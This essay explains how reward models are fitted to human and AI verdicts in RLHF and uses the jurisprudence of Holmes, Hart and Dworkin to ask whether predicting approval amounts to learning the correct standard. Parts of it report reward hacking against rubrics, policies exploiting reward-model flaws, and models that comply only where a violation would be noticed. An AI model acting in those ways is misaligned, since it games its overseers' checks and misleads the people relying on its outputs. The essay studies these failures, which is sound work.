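# Predicting what evaluators will approve versus tracking what is actually correct

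## How models are trained on human judgments, and what is in question

Developers build a large language model in stages. During pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a passage but is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a pretrained model that was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the pretrained model into one that answers questions. For much of this work, developers rely on people's judgments of which outputs are good, because most people can pick the better of two answers even though nobody can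 write a formula for a good answer to most requests.

People who judge a model's outputs usually have a standard in mind, such as that a summary should match its source or that a program should do what the customer asked for. They sometimes misapply it. Training gives the model their judgments but not the standard behind them, so it is an open question whether a model that becomes good at predicting those judgments, or at winning favorable ones, also follows the standard.

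An evaluator is any person or system that judges an output, and each of its judgments is a verdict. Approval is a favourable verdict, deserved or not. An output is correct if it meets the standard the evaluator was supposed to apply. Such a standard is called a norm, and it determines both whether an answer is right and whether a verdict on that answer is mistaken.

### From comparisons to a score

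The classic procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022, and Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train the pretrained model on example questions and answers (around 10,000 in the early recipes) so that it responds in the right format. They then collect human comparisons and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

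In the second step, a rater sees a prompt with two outputs and chooses between them. Some interfaces let the rater record how strong the preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly keep only which output the rater chose. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a prompt and an output into one number, the reward *r*. Developers fit this number with a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. For two outputs A and B to the same prompt,

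P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give each answer a one-half probability of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of about 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log(probability) over all comparisons, using the model's probability for the answer the rater actually chose. The formula uses only the gaps between rewards, so adding ten to every reward would not change the probabilities, and the scale has no fixed zero or pass mark. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative shown.

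In the third step the language model takes the name that reinforcement learning gives to any rule from situations to actions: it is the policy. The policy writes outputs to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that higher-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, so that the policy maximises

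average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

where the divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β sets how much that movement costs. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts to fit its reward model and 31,000 for this last step. In the last step the reward model stands in for the raters, and no person needs to look at the outputs it scores.

Researchers have been careful about how much they read into the reward. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) chose the term "reward model" because it describes a target for optimisation, which they distinguished from an accurate representation of human values.

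### An example: summaries of medical trials

Suppose a developer wants a model to summarise reports of medical trials and hires raters to compare pairs of summaries. The raters have two minutes for each comparison, which is long enough to read both summaries and skim the report, but they do not open the data tables. One summary states confidently that the drug works. The other says that the trial leaves the matter uncertain and explains why. The tables support the hedged summary and contradict the confident one, but raters prefer the confident one 60% of the time.

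Write *d* for the reward of the wrong summary minus the reward of the right one. Over many such comparisons the average loss is

−0.6 × ln(P) − 0.4 × ln(1 − P), with P = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

and it reaches its minimum where P equals 0.6, the share of raters who chose the wrong summary. Solving for the gap gives d = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of the wrong summary.

The reward model predicts the raters' judgments exactly, which was its task. The error is in the judgments themselves, so using ten times as many raters under the same conditions would only make the 0.41 figure more precise. A policy trained against this reward model receives a higher reward for the wrong kind of summary than for the right kind, and training can turn this modest bias into a consistent pattern.

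The fitted gap also doesn't show why raters preferred one response to the other. Suppose two summaries are accurate, one with bullet points and one without, and 60% of raters prefer the one with bullet points. The fitted gap is again 0.41. Lambert contrasts a request for a poem about an optimistic goldfish, where two poems may differ only in how much people like them, with a question about who is president, which has a right answer. Comparison data put both kinds of case on a single scale, so the reward does not distinguish a difference of taste from an error of fact.

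The raters' verdicts still contain a good deal of real information about accuracy. When a summary gets the name of the drug wrong or contradicts the first page of the report, most raters catch it within two minutes. Their verdicts mislead mainly when only the tables would expose the error. On most of the data, therefore, a model that learned to prefer accurate summaries would agree with one that learned to prefer summaries that look accurate after two minutes.

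### Tests and AI judges as evaluators

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of verdicts. One reason is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, while one from a strong AI model costs under a cent. The other reason is that some tasks can be checked automatically. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines it, a fixed function replaces the reward model and gives a positive reward if an output is correct and no reward otherwise.

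Recent models mix these kinds of evaluator. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report from NVIDIA, describes a training stage that routes each output to the verifier or reward model for its type of task. For competitive programming, the system compiles the policy's code and runs it against tests, giving a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. For mathematics and science, in a later stage, another company's language model judges whether the answer is right. For ordinary conversation, a reward model that writes out its reasoning compares the policy's reply with a fixed reply from a third model. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek kept simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, it replaced conventional reward models with an AI judge that scores outputs against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria.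 The policy itself also serves as this judge.

The question about raters also applies to all of these evaluators. For example, tests for a list-sorting program might check a few dozen lists. They approve any program that returns the right results on those lists, including one that has merely stored the results, but a correct program must sort every list. Such tests are far more reliable than a hurried rater and are often good enough, but a program that passes them has been approved and may still be incorrect.

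Rubrics leave a similar gap. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a policy before and after training against rubric scores, and used a panel of three stronger AI models as judges. When the judges worked from the rubric they preferred the trained policy. When strong judges assessed overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the policy as it had been before training. The gains lay mostly in criteria that ask whether something is present, such as completeness. Better judges did not close the gap, because the rubric itself left out some of the ways in which an answer can be bad. (The rubric-free judges are AI models too, and their preference is evidence about quality rather than a measurement of it.)

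Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data have little noise but more bias. In the medical example, an AI judge that reads the data tables would remove the raters' error. One that favors confident summaries, as the raters do, might choose the wrong summary 95% of the time instead of 60%, which would make the fitted gap ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.9, or seven times as large.

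### What the predictor learned and what the policy learned

Discussions of RLHF often conflate two questions, although answering one does not settle the other. The first is what a reward model that predicts raters' verdicts well has learned about the standard they were applying. The second is what a policy is disposed to do after it has been trained to score highly on that reward model.

A reward model could forecast the medical raters more closely by representing whether a summary fits the report, since raters penalize the mismatches they notice. It might also represent whether a summary fits the tables, and that raters rarely look there. Such a model would contain a good deal of information about accuracy, but it would still give the wrong summary its extra 0.41, because that is the correct forecast of the raters' judgment. A policy trained against the model receives only that score, which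 reflects predicted approval, and not the model's information about correctness.

Conversely, a crude reward model that responds to a few surface features might, on an easy set of reports, push a policy towards accurate summaries. The policy may also keep habits from pretraining that the reward doesn't change. Researchers can find out what a predictor has learned by testing its forecasts on new cases or examining its internal workings, but to find out what a policy does, they have to observe its behavior, especially where approval and correctness differ. DeepSeek uses one network as both judge and policy, which makes the two harder to distinguish in practice. Even so, judging answers well and giving good answers are separate abilities, and a network could have one without the other.

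### Judge, lawyer and client

The rater, reward model and policy in RLHF have roles like those of a judge, a lawyer and a client. The rater decides, the reward model learns from past decisions to predict new ones, and the policy acts on those predictions. The medical raters resemble a court that spends two minutes on each case and never looks at the exhibits. A good lawyer in that court learns to predict its errors along with its sound rulings, and reports both to the client without distinguishing them.

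Two clients can follow the same tax advice with different aims. Suppose a statute forbids a certain deduction, but the local court has long misread the statute and always allows the deduction. A client who only wants to avoid penalties will claim it, while one who wants to obey the statute will not. If the two file identical returns in every other respect, an observer who had seen only returns where this deduction did not come up could not tell which client had which aim.

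The comparison is imperfect because a lawyer's client already has aims and can ask for the reasons behind a forecast, whereas training shapes the policy's dispositions through the score and, in the classic procedure, gives no reasons. The comparison works better for the rater's verdict, which enters the training data whether or not the rater opened the tables, just as a court's ruling takes effect even when the court has the law wrong.

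Legal philosophy is useful here because scholars have debated for more than a century whether a legal rule is anything more than a prediction of what courts will decide. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes approached law from the standpoint of a "bad man" who cares only about what the courts will do to him. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that people who live under a rule also use it as a standard for judging conduct, including their own. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) applies this contrast to AI agents and argues that an agent with the attitude Hart described would, at least in theory, comply even without the threat of sanctions. The legal debate has also produced detailed answers about what it means to call a final verdict wrong and how following a rule differs from anticipating its enforcement, questions that machine learning researchers have faced only recently.

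There are four positions on how predicting evaluators' judgments relates to learning the norm itself. One form of legal realism holds that law consists of what courts do and of predictions of it, so a model that predicted evaluators perfectly would have nothing more to learn about the norm. Legal positivism, in Hart's version, holds that officials accept rules as standards and can misapply them, so a model that predicts their verdicts perfectly may still be predicting mistakes. A third view, more optimistic about training, is that the norm is the best explanation of a large body of good judgments, and that a model which learns to predict enough of them will also learn the norm. *Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) defends the fourth, sceptical view that scored behaviour cannot distinguish a model that always complies with a norm from one that complies only where a violation might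 be noticed.

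## The realist view: a norm is a prediction of verdicts

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), an address to law students in Boston, Holmes defined law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts, argued that people pay lawyers because judges can call on the power of the state to enforce their decisions, and clients want to know when they risk facing that power. A lawyer's work is therefore to predict, using statutes and reports of past cases as evidence. He saw most legal thinking as an effort to make these predictions more precise and fit them together.

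He explained even the choice of relevant facts this way: a fact matters legally if it changes the prediction of the court's decision. A lawyer who presents a contract case doesn't mention that the client wore a white hat when making the contract, because the court would decide the same way regardless of the hat.

Holmes asked the students to look at law as a "bad man" would. The bad man doesn't care about ethics, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail, so he has as much reason as anyone to find out what the courts will do. For him, a legal duty is a prediction that he will suffer some penalty if he does or fails to do a certain thing. The duty to keep a contract, for example, means that he will have to pay damages if he breaks it, and nothing else. He also sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount, and Holmes thought the civil law gave him little reason to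 see one. Someone who takes property has to pay its fair value whether a statute permitted the taking or he took it wrongfully and can't give it back.

Ordinary people seem to distinguish a penalty from a price. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a study by Gneezy and Rustichini in which daycare centers began fining parents who collected their children late. Late pickups increased, because parents saw the fine as a price for permission to be late. Before the fine, some of them had apparently treated punctuality as a duty in a sense that Holmes's definition leaves out. Holmes could accept this, since he was telling lawyers how to study law, not explaining why people obey it.

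Holmes wanted a clear line between law and morals for people who advise clients. The law borrows words such as "malice" and "negligence" from moral language, and lawyers easily slip from the legal meaning to the moral one. Holmes told of a parson who, about three hundred years earlier, had repeated in a sermon the story of a man who helped to torture a saint and later died in torment. The man was still alive, heard the sermon, and sued. The chief justice told the jury that the parson was not liable, because he had told the story innocently, without malice. By 1897 a court could hold a speaker liable for a damaging falsehood even if he bore no ill will, although lawyers still called such conduct malicious in their pleadings. A client who relied on the everyday meaning of the word would have misunderstood the law. Holmes denied that separating law from morals in this way was cynical. He described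 the law as a record of society's moral life, and asked the students to put morality aside only while they learned what the law was.

### What the realists were claiming

In the 1920s and 1930s, the legal realists, a group of American lawyers and scholars, took up Holmes's skepticism about legal rules. Scholars still disagree about whether they or Holmes meant prediction as a definition of law. The answer affects how strongly their work supports the claim that a perfect predictor of verdicts has learned the norm.

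Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, separates two claims that Holmes did not distinguish: that law consists of predictions of court decisions, and that the way to understand law is to look at it as the bad man does. Neither implies the other. Law could consist of predictions and still give people moral reasons to obey it. And a man who cares only about consequences would want to predict more than court decisions. He would also want to know his chances of getting away with it, since a court order that the sheriff never enforces does him no harm. When Luban wrote, the US tax authority picked only 2% of returns for random audits, and a bad man would be more interested in that figure than in what he owed.

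Holmes's bad man wants to know what a court would do if his case came up, and then he either obeys or accepts the penalty. He never considers his chances of getting caught, and Luban finds him rather tame. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, 2026) describes two ways an AI model can fail if it treats a norm only as a penalty to weigh against the gain from breaking it. It may violate the norm because detection is unlikely, or because the gain is worth the penalty even if detection is certain. Holmes's bad man breaks rules only for the second reason.

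Luban also finds in Holmes an account of judicial error that later readers missed. Hart and others objected to the prediction theory on the grounds that a judge can't decide a case by predicting her own decision. Luban made the same objection in four publications before concluding that it doesn't apply to Holmes. On his reading, Holmes thought that judges were also making predictions, about the direction of the law and what later judges would do. A judge who lays down a rule predicts that later courts will follow it, and she is wrong if they overturn it or find ways around it. Luban still rejects the theory. If a good ruling is simply one that history goes on to favor, judges should choose whichever view they expect to prevail, and he doesn't accept that this is the same as deciding well.

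Leiter, in *What is a realist theory of law?* (2020), argues that the American realists wanted to explain how judges decide cases and had no interest in defining law. Statutes, precedents and accepted methods of interpretation rule out some decisions but often leave a judge several to choose from, especially on appeal. The realists looked for what makes judges choose one. Holtermann (2016), in *Getting Real or Staying Positive?*, illustrates the point with a rule against vehicles in a park. A family that drives its SUV through the park for the scenery plainly breaks the rule. But the wording doesn't settle whether the rule excludes a man in a wheelchair, or a military truck meant for a war memorial. In such cases a realist would look at other influences on the decision, such as the judge's sense of what is fair on the facts.

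On this reading, realists need rules that exist apart from decisions. They can't show that judges depart from the rules, or that the rules leave a case open, without first saying what the rules are. Leiter concludes that a realist must be a positivist about which rules are valid. In his example, driving slightly above the speed limit is illegal even on roads where everyone knows that the police will ignore it. A perfect forecast of enforcement would therefore miss the rule. If Leiter is right about the realists, they give little support to the view that learning a norm is only learning to predict verdicts, although their methods would be useful for studying why raters choose as they do.

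Other scholars think Leiter makes realism too modest. Dagan (2024), in *The Real Legacy of American Legal Realism*, objects that Leiter reduces it to a description of how judges decide and overlooks the realists' distinction between legal doctrine and law. Green (2005), in *Legal Realism as Theory of Law*, defends the view that the realists had a theory of law itself. In his review *Leiter on the Legal Realists* (2011), Green separates a prediction theory that reduces law to particular judgments from one that reduces it to regularities in how judges and other officials behave. He attributes the second to the realists and suggests that it fits Leiter's picture of them as wanting to study law empirically. The labels are also disputed, and *The Descending Trail* (1997) counts both the prediction theory and the bad man as parts of "Holmesian positivism".

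### Carrying the theory over to reward models

Grant and Wischik (2020), in *On the path to AI*, compare machine learning to Holmes's legal philosophy. Reward modeling fits the analogy closely, at least if law consists of regularities. A reward model fits tendencies across thousands of choices rather than storing each one. A realist can therefore say that a rater got a comparison wrong, for example by clicking the wrong button, because that choice departs from the pattern. But nothing could show that the pattern itself is wrong, since on this theory the pattern is the norm.

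Courts ignore the white hat, so lawyers can too. But raters may well respond to bullet points or a confident tone, and a reward model has to account for whatever influences them. If the norm is the pattern of verdicts, then bullet points are part of the norm, whether or not the raters' instructions mention them.

Some AI researchers define norms in a similar way. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) counts a choice as normative when a general social convention encourages it or discourages the alternative. In the simulations of *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), agents comply with a rule if they avoid whatever their group classifies as punishable, and they don't need to understand what a rule is. These definitions suit dress codes and other conventions, where a group's reactions plausibly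 make the rule what it is. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) instead treats punishment as evidence that a norm exists and as a motive to comply with it. On this view, a group can punish the wrong things, because evidence can mislead.

A realist can defend the stronger claim, that verdicts are all there is to correctness, by pointing to how people check answers. Suppose a developer suspects that raters have misjudged a medical summary and asks a statistician to read the trial's data tables. The statistician's opinion is another verdict, and if someone doubts it and a second statistician reviews it, that review is a verdict too. Nobody compares the summary with accuracy directly, only with somebody's judgment of accuracy. So if a model could predict every verdict that anyone would ever give, no one could point to anything about correctness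 that it had left out.

This is a useful reminder that developers can't simply look up what is correct. But the argument draws a conclusion about what correctness is from how people find out what is correct. People measure the temperature of a house with thermometers, but every thermometer in the house may read two degrees too high. The argument also assumes a model that predicts every possible verdict, including the statisticians'. An actual reward model learns from the verdicts a developer collected from particular people working under particular conditions.

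Luban's point about the sheriff raises a further difficulty. In the last step of RLHF, the consequences for the policy come from the reward model, not the raters. If the reward model mispredicts what raters would choose, the policy still gets the mistaken score. A consistent bad man in the policy's position would study the reward model and ignore the raters. He would regard an output that exploits a flaw in the reward model as lawful, even if every rater would hate it. A realist who finds this absurd can insist that the raters' verdicts are the ones that count. But then those verdicts count even where they have no consequences for the policy, so consequences can't be what makes them the norm.

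### Prose, policy and medical summaries

Suppose a user asks a model to rewrite a letter to a friend, reads two versions carefully and likes one better. No expert can show her that she is mistaken about which she likes, and she asked for a letter she likes, so her approval makes the answer correct. The law has similar cases. A contract for a portrait may require that it satisfy the sitter, and if the sitter honestly dislikes it, the painter hasn't fulfilled the contract. A model that perfectly predicted this user's verdicts would have nothing left to learn about how to write for her, but predicting other people's verdicts isn't enough. If 60% of raters prefer bullet points, a reward model that pools their choices without information about individual users will favor bullet points for everyone, including people who hate them.

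A contested policy question is harder, such as whether a city should charge drivers to enter its center. Suppose raters compare an answer in favor with an answer against. Holmes thought that judges who settle such questions are weighing competing social interests, often without realizing it, and that their decision can only express "the preference of a given body in a given time and place". He criticized treating a disagreement between judges as if one side had made an arithmetic mistake. A realist would extend this to raters. If 60% prefer the answer in favor, that is what these raters want, and raters in another city might split the other way without either group being wrong.

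That is plausible for the choice between quieter streets and cheaper driving, but the answers also make factual claims. One may say that a charge elsewhere halved traffic when it cut it by only a tenth, and that figure is false whatever raters prefer. The developer may also have told raters to reward a fair account of both sides, whatever they think of the conclusion. A rater who then marks an answer down because she disagrees with it has misapplied the instruction. If most raters do the same, the reward model learns a political preference that the developer asked raters to set aside.

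The medical summaries are closer to sums, because the trial's tables contradict the confident summary even though 60% of the hurried raters preferred it. If all of them had preferred it, the raters would be easier to predict, but the summary would be no more accurate. Anyone with the tables could show the raters the error, and most would presumably agree that they had made a mistake rather than say that their tastes had changed.

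### What better-informed evaluators would decide

A realist's best reply is that calling the 60% of raters "wrong" means only that better-informed evaluators would decide otherwise. With an hour and the tables, most of the raters would choose the hedged summary. Correctness would still consist of verdicts, but of the ones people would give in better conditions. Holmes, as Luban describes him, comes close to this view when he treats a ruling as a prediction that later courts can falsify, although later courts may be no better informed.

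The reply explains how a whole group of evaluators can be wrong without appealing to a standard that nobody could apply. It also gives sensible results in other cases. More information would probably not change the letter writer's preference. Better-informed raters would reject the false traffic figure but might still disagree about the charge.

However, the reply gives up the claim that matters most for training. Suppose that 95% of raters who had spent an hour with the tables would choose the hedged summary. The reward gap that fits their verdicts, again for the wrong summary minus the right one, is

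ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ −2.9

compared with +0.41 for the verdicts that the developer collected. The signs are opposite, so training on the collected verdicts pushes the policy towards the summary that informed raters would reject. On the original theory, a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly had learned the whole norm. By the realist's revised standard, it has learned the wrong answer.

The collected verdicts are now only evidence about the idealized ones. They are good evidence where hurried and informed raters would agree, but developers can't tell from the comparison data which cases those are. They can try to collect verdicts from people better placed to judge. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), for example, proposes taking feedback from court opinions, arguing that ordinary feedback rests on unsubstantiated human judgments. Judges hear evidence and argument from both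 sides, so their opinions on legal questions may well be closer to informed verdicts. But these are still the verdicts of actual judges, and higher courts sometimes reverse them.

The realist also has to say what makes an evaluator better informed. Someone who had studied the drug company's marketing plans would know more than the raters did, but that knowledge wouldn't make her a better judge of the summary. The tables matter because the raters' task was to decide whether the summary matches the trial. If the realist uses that task to choose the right conditions for the idealized verdict, then the standard is already set before the verdict, which only describes what meets it.

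Leiter's account of legitimacy suggests a way around this. He counts a judge's interpretation as legitimate if other legal officials in fact accept it, whether or not some further standard justifies it. A realist could likewise define better conditions as those the evaluators themselves would defer to. Having read the tables would then be a better condition if the raters would agree that the opinion of someone who had read them should override their own. The same test would exclude the marketing plans if the raters wouldn't defer to someone who had read those. This definition requires only facts about the raters' attitudes. But raters with these attitudes already treat their own verdicts as open to correction, so a realist who relies on them has accepted much of what Hart said about rules.

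## The positivist view: verdicts apply a rule that exists apart from them

Hart answered the prediction theory in *The Concept of Law* (1961), mainly in chapter VII, "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism". He thought that a court usually decides a case by applying an existing rule, and can therefore apply it wrongly. He didn't think that courts were especially reliable or that legal rules were always clear.

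Such a rule exists because of how people behave, whether or not it is a good one. In section 3 of the chapter, Hart gives two conditions for saying that a rule binds judges: judges generally comply with it, and when one doesn't, most of the others treat that as wrong. This reliance on social facts makes Hart a legal positivist.

In reward modeling, the rating guideline corresponds to the rule. A developer might, for example, instruct raters to prefer the summary that matches the trial report. The label, which records which output a rater chose, corresponds to the ruling.

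### What makes a click a verdict

In section 2, Hart imagines a community whose members can make decisions and predict them but have no notion of a rule. They might notice that one woman often settles quarrels and learn to predict how she will settle the next one. But they couldn't say that she is a judge and her neighbor isn't, because only a rule giving her authority to decide would make her one. Habitual obedience can't replace that rule, since a newly appointed judge has authority on her first day, before anyone has formed a habit of obeying her. Hart concludes that nobody can consistently hold that there are court decisions but no rules.

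A developer relies on similar rules. Its database may contain clicks from trained raters, from engineers testing the interface, and from a contractor who clicked at random. Before fitting a reward model, the developer has to decide which clicks are verdicts. The pattern in the data can't settle this, because it depends on which clicks the developer keeps.

Hart admitted that this argument has limits. A skeptic can accept that rules create courts and still say that nothing binds the judges once they are in office. Likewise, a developer can have strict rules about who counts as a rater and then treat whatever those raters choose as the standard.

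Someone who takes what Hart called the internal point of view toward a rule uses it as a standard. She follows it, cites it when she criticizes others, and accepts criticism based on it. Someone who takes only the external point of view records what people do and predicts what they will do next, including whom they will punish. Hart thought anyone could observe that many people take the internal point of view toward the law. For example, a driver who complains that another car ran a red light is using the rule to criticize the other driver, not to estimate the chance of a fine.

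Raters can take the same attitude toward a guideline. Suppose two raters disagree about a pair of summaries and ask a supervisor to settle it. One appeals to the guideline by pointing out that the confident summary gives the wrong dose. It would be strange to reply that most raters would have chosen that summary anyway. But the database stores her choice without her argument. The developer then fits the reward model to a record that an outside observer could have compiled without knowing that a guideline existed.

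### Judges and raters as forecasters

Hart gave prediction a large place in legal practice. But at the end of section 3 he argues that the prediction theory can't describe what courts do when they state a rule, since a judge can't decide a case by predicting her own decision. Either she uses the rule as a standard, or she mentions it only to cover a free choice. (Luban's answer on Holmes's behalf, that judges predict what later judges will do, leaves those later judges with the same question.)

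Hart also explains why lawyers' predictions succeed. Anyone who knows chess can reliably predict that a player will move a bishop diagonally, because players treat the diagonal move as the rule. In the same way, a lawyer can forecast a ruling because she knows that judges are trying to follow the statute, not to forecast rulings themselves.

A developer who pays raters for agreeing with one another could lead them to choose answers they know are wrong. Suppose each medical rater earns a bonus when her choice matches that of a second rater, chosen at random. One rater checks the data tables and sees that the hedged summary is right, but she also knows that 60% of the others choose the confident one. Voting for the confident summary gives her a 60% chance of the bonus, while voting for the hedged one gives her a 40% chance. If she cares only about the bonus, she will choose the confident summary.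 This example is inferred from the incentive, not from observations of real raters.

Before the bonus, two raters choosing independently would agree with probability

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

If every rater reasons as she does, agreement rises from 52% to 100%, but the share of correct verdicts falls from 40% to zero. A developer who measured label quality by agreement would see a large improvement.

The raters in this example are predicting one another's choices, and nothing ties their predictions to the trial. They would agree just as well on the hedged summary, or on whichever summary was longer, if each expected the others to choose it. Real raters may care about being right, and a small bonus may change little. A developer could also pay raters for matching answers that an expert has checked against the tables, which would give those who wanted the bonus a reason to open the tables themselves.

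### Final rulings that can be wrong

Section 3 discusses the version of the skeptic's argument that Hart found most interesting. A supreme court has the last word, so if it misreads a statute, its ruling stands until the legislature changes the law. Saying the court was wrong changes nobody's rights, and it can therefore seem pedantic to deny that the law is whatever the court says it is.

Hart replies with the example of a game. At first the players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule, and they mostly agree. Then they appoint an official scorer and make his rulings final. From then on, the score is what the scorer says it is, in the sense that no player's opinion can change it. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. He might make an honest mistake, or be drunk, and record a run in cricket when the batsman never moved. The run counts, although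 he was wrong to record it. The players could set up an appeal, but appeals have to end with somebody who can also make mistakes.

Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is whatever the scorer chooses. The scorer can't make a mistake in that game, because there is no separate rule for him to misapply.

In scorer's discretion, a player's statement of the score can only be a prediction of what the scorer will rule. In ordinary cricket, a player who says "that wasn't a run" is applying the scoring rule, just as the scorer should. If the scorer disagrees, the player's statement has no effect on the score, but Hart thinks it would be absurd to call it a prediction that turned out false.

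A developer who fits a reward model to labels alone treats rating as a game of scorer's discretion. In the medical example, the best-fitting reward gap was 0.41 in favor of the wrong summary, and it gives an average loss of about 0.673. Suppose a reward model instead gave the hedged summary the advantage, by the same margin. Its loss would be

−0.6 × ln(0.4) − 0.4 × ln(0.6) ≈ 0.754

The loss is higher, so further training would push the model back toward favoring the wrong summary. The model was right about the summaries, just as the player was right about the run. But the formula measures error only by distance from the labels, so a correct application of the guideline counts as a bad prediction. Developers can have someone check a sample of labels against the guideline and discard those that misapply it, which makes sense only if labels can be wrong.

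*Final But Not Infallible* (1998) examines a related puzzle about verdicts. When an umpire calls a player out, he seems both to report a fact and to make it official. If making something official also made it true, convicting an innocent man would make him guilty. The paper avoids this result by separating two discussions, one between the two sides and one between the judge and her critics. The verdict ends the first. In the second, the judge has to defend her verdict with facts and legal rules against anyone who thinks she got the law wrong, and she can lose that argument on appeal. Until the conviction is overturned, the innocent man counts as guilty in law even though he did not commit the crime.

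A label likewise settles what the dataset records and expresses a rater's claim that one output meets the guideline better than the other. Anyone disputing that claim would need the rater's reasons, which comparison data usually leave out.

Hart recognized that a rule can survive only so much error. If the scorer ignores the scoring rule often enough and the players go along with it, they are no longer playing cricket. The fact that most of the medical raters choose the wrong summary doesn't show that they are close to that point, because the 60% figure covers only cases where the error shows up in the tables, which they don't open. In those cases they lack the evidence they need to apply the rule, like a scorer who can't see the far end of the pitch.

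If the raters instead looked at the tables and still chose the confident summary because readers enjoy confidence, they would be applying another standard, and their labels would provide little information about the developer's. The comparison with law also fails here, because a rule binding judges disappears if judges stop accepting it, but the developer's guideline would remain the standard the raters were supposed to apply even if all of them ignored it.

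### Vehicles in the park

Guidelines don't decide every case. In section 1, Hart discusses the rule against vehicles in a park, which Holtermann used to show where realists look for other influences on judges. The rule plainly keeps out cars, buses and motorcycles, but it is less clear whether it keeps out roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. General words have a settled core of clear cases and an edge where their application is doubtful, a feature Hart called "open texture".

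He argued that lawmakers can't remove the uncertainty at the edge of a rule because they don't know every situation that will arise, and they haven't decided what they want in the situations they haven't thought of. A council that bans vehicles has chosen quiet over cars, but it has never weighed quiet against the pleasure children get from toy cars. Adding definitions helps, but definitions also use general words whose application is uncertain in some cases.

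Teaching by example leaves even more open. In Hart's illustration, a father takes off his hat in church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy could wonder whether he has to use the same hand, do it as slowly, or put the hat under the seat. He manages because he has some idea of what adults care about. A label is the same kind of example, with even less explanation. It shows that a rater chose one summary over another, but the chosen summary may be more accurate, longer and more formal. The guideline specifies which of these features is supposed to matter.

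Hart warned against overstating the contrast between rules and examples. In borderline cases, a rule works much like an example, because the judge has to decide whether a toy car resembles an ordinary car closely enough in the respects that matter.

Hart thought that judges have discretion in such cases. They can choose reasonably among the alternatives the rule leaves open, but the rule doesn't make one choice correct. He even accepted that lawyers can often offer only a guarded prediction of what the court will do in these cases. So positivism agrees with realism about some verdicts. Suppose a summary omits a mild side effect that 3 of 900 patients reported, and the guideline says only that a summary should match the report. If raters split 60 to 40 over the omission, Hart could say that neither group is mistaken, and a reward model that predicts the split may have missed nothing. If the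 tables contradict the summary and raters split 60 to 40, one group is mistaken, but the split looks the same in the data.

Courts gradually settle doubtful cases, because each ruling can serve as a precedent for later ones. One rater's choice doesn't bind the next, so raters can keep disagreeing about side effects indefinitely unless the developer revises the guideline.

### Dworkin's reply

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, rejected Hart's account of doubtful cases. He held that law contains principles of justice and fairness as well as rules, and that these principles still bind a judge when no rule settles a case. He concluded that a hard case has a right answer even if competent lawyers disagree about it.

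*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) summarizes how Dworkin's ideal judge would look for that answer. The judge first lists possible interpretations of the earlier cases. She then discards any that don't fit most of the important cases or that express no principle of justice. If several survive, she chooses the one that shows the community's legal record in the best moral light.

Dworkin's criticism of Hart depends on what "discretion" means. A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has to use judgment, but his orders give him a standard. A sergeant told to pick any five men has discretion in a strong sense, because his orders contain no standard for choosing. Dworkin argued that positivists have to say judges have discretion in this strong sense.

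Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, defends Hart against this charge. A judge in a hard case still has a duty to consider precedents and reason from them by analogy. Such reasoning doesn't force a single result, but it is more constrained than picking any five men. Shiner thinks Hart invited the misunderstanding by writing about "gaps" and areas left "open", as if there were no law there. He also finds a passage in the postscript to the second edition that comes close to what Dworkin alleged, where Hart says that analogies and principles only postpone the moment when a judge has to make new law.

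If Dworkin is right, raters can be wrong about the side effect too, even though the guideline doesn't mention side effects. They should ask what the summaries are for, and if patients will use them to decide whether to take the drug, that is a reason to mention the side effect. On Shiner's reading of Hart, raters should also consider how they treated similar omissions, although this may not lead them all to the same answer. In both accounts, reasons bear on the hard cases, and a record of how many raters chose each summary doesn't include those reasons.

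Dworkin's method also treats past verdicts differently from reward modeling. Caputo points out that fitting the precedents, in Dworkin's sense, involves more than finding the best statistical fit. One standard for the medical summaries is that a summary should match the report. Another is that it should appear to match the report after two minutes' reading. The second fits the raters' verdicts better because it accounts for their mistakes, but Dworkin's judge would reject it because nobody could defend it as a principle for summarizing medical trials. A developer who selects a reward model only by its fit to the labels would get something closer to the second standard.

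### Jurisprudence applied to AI training

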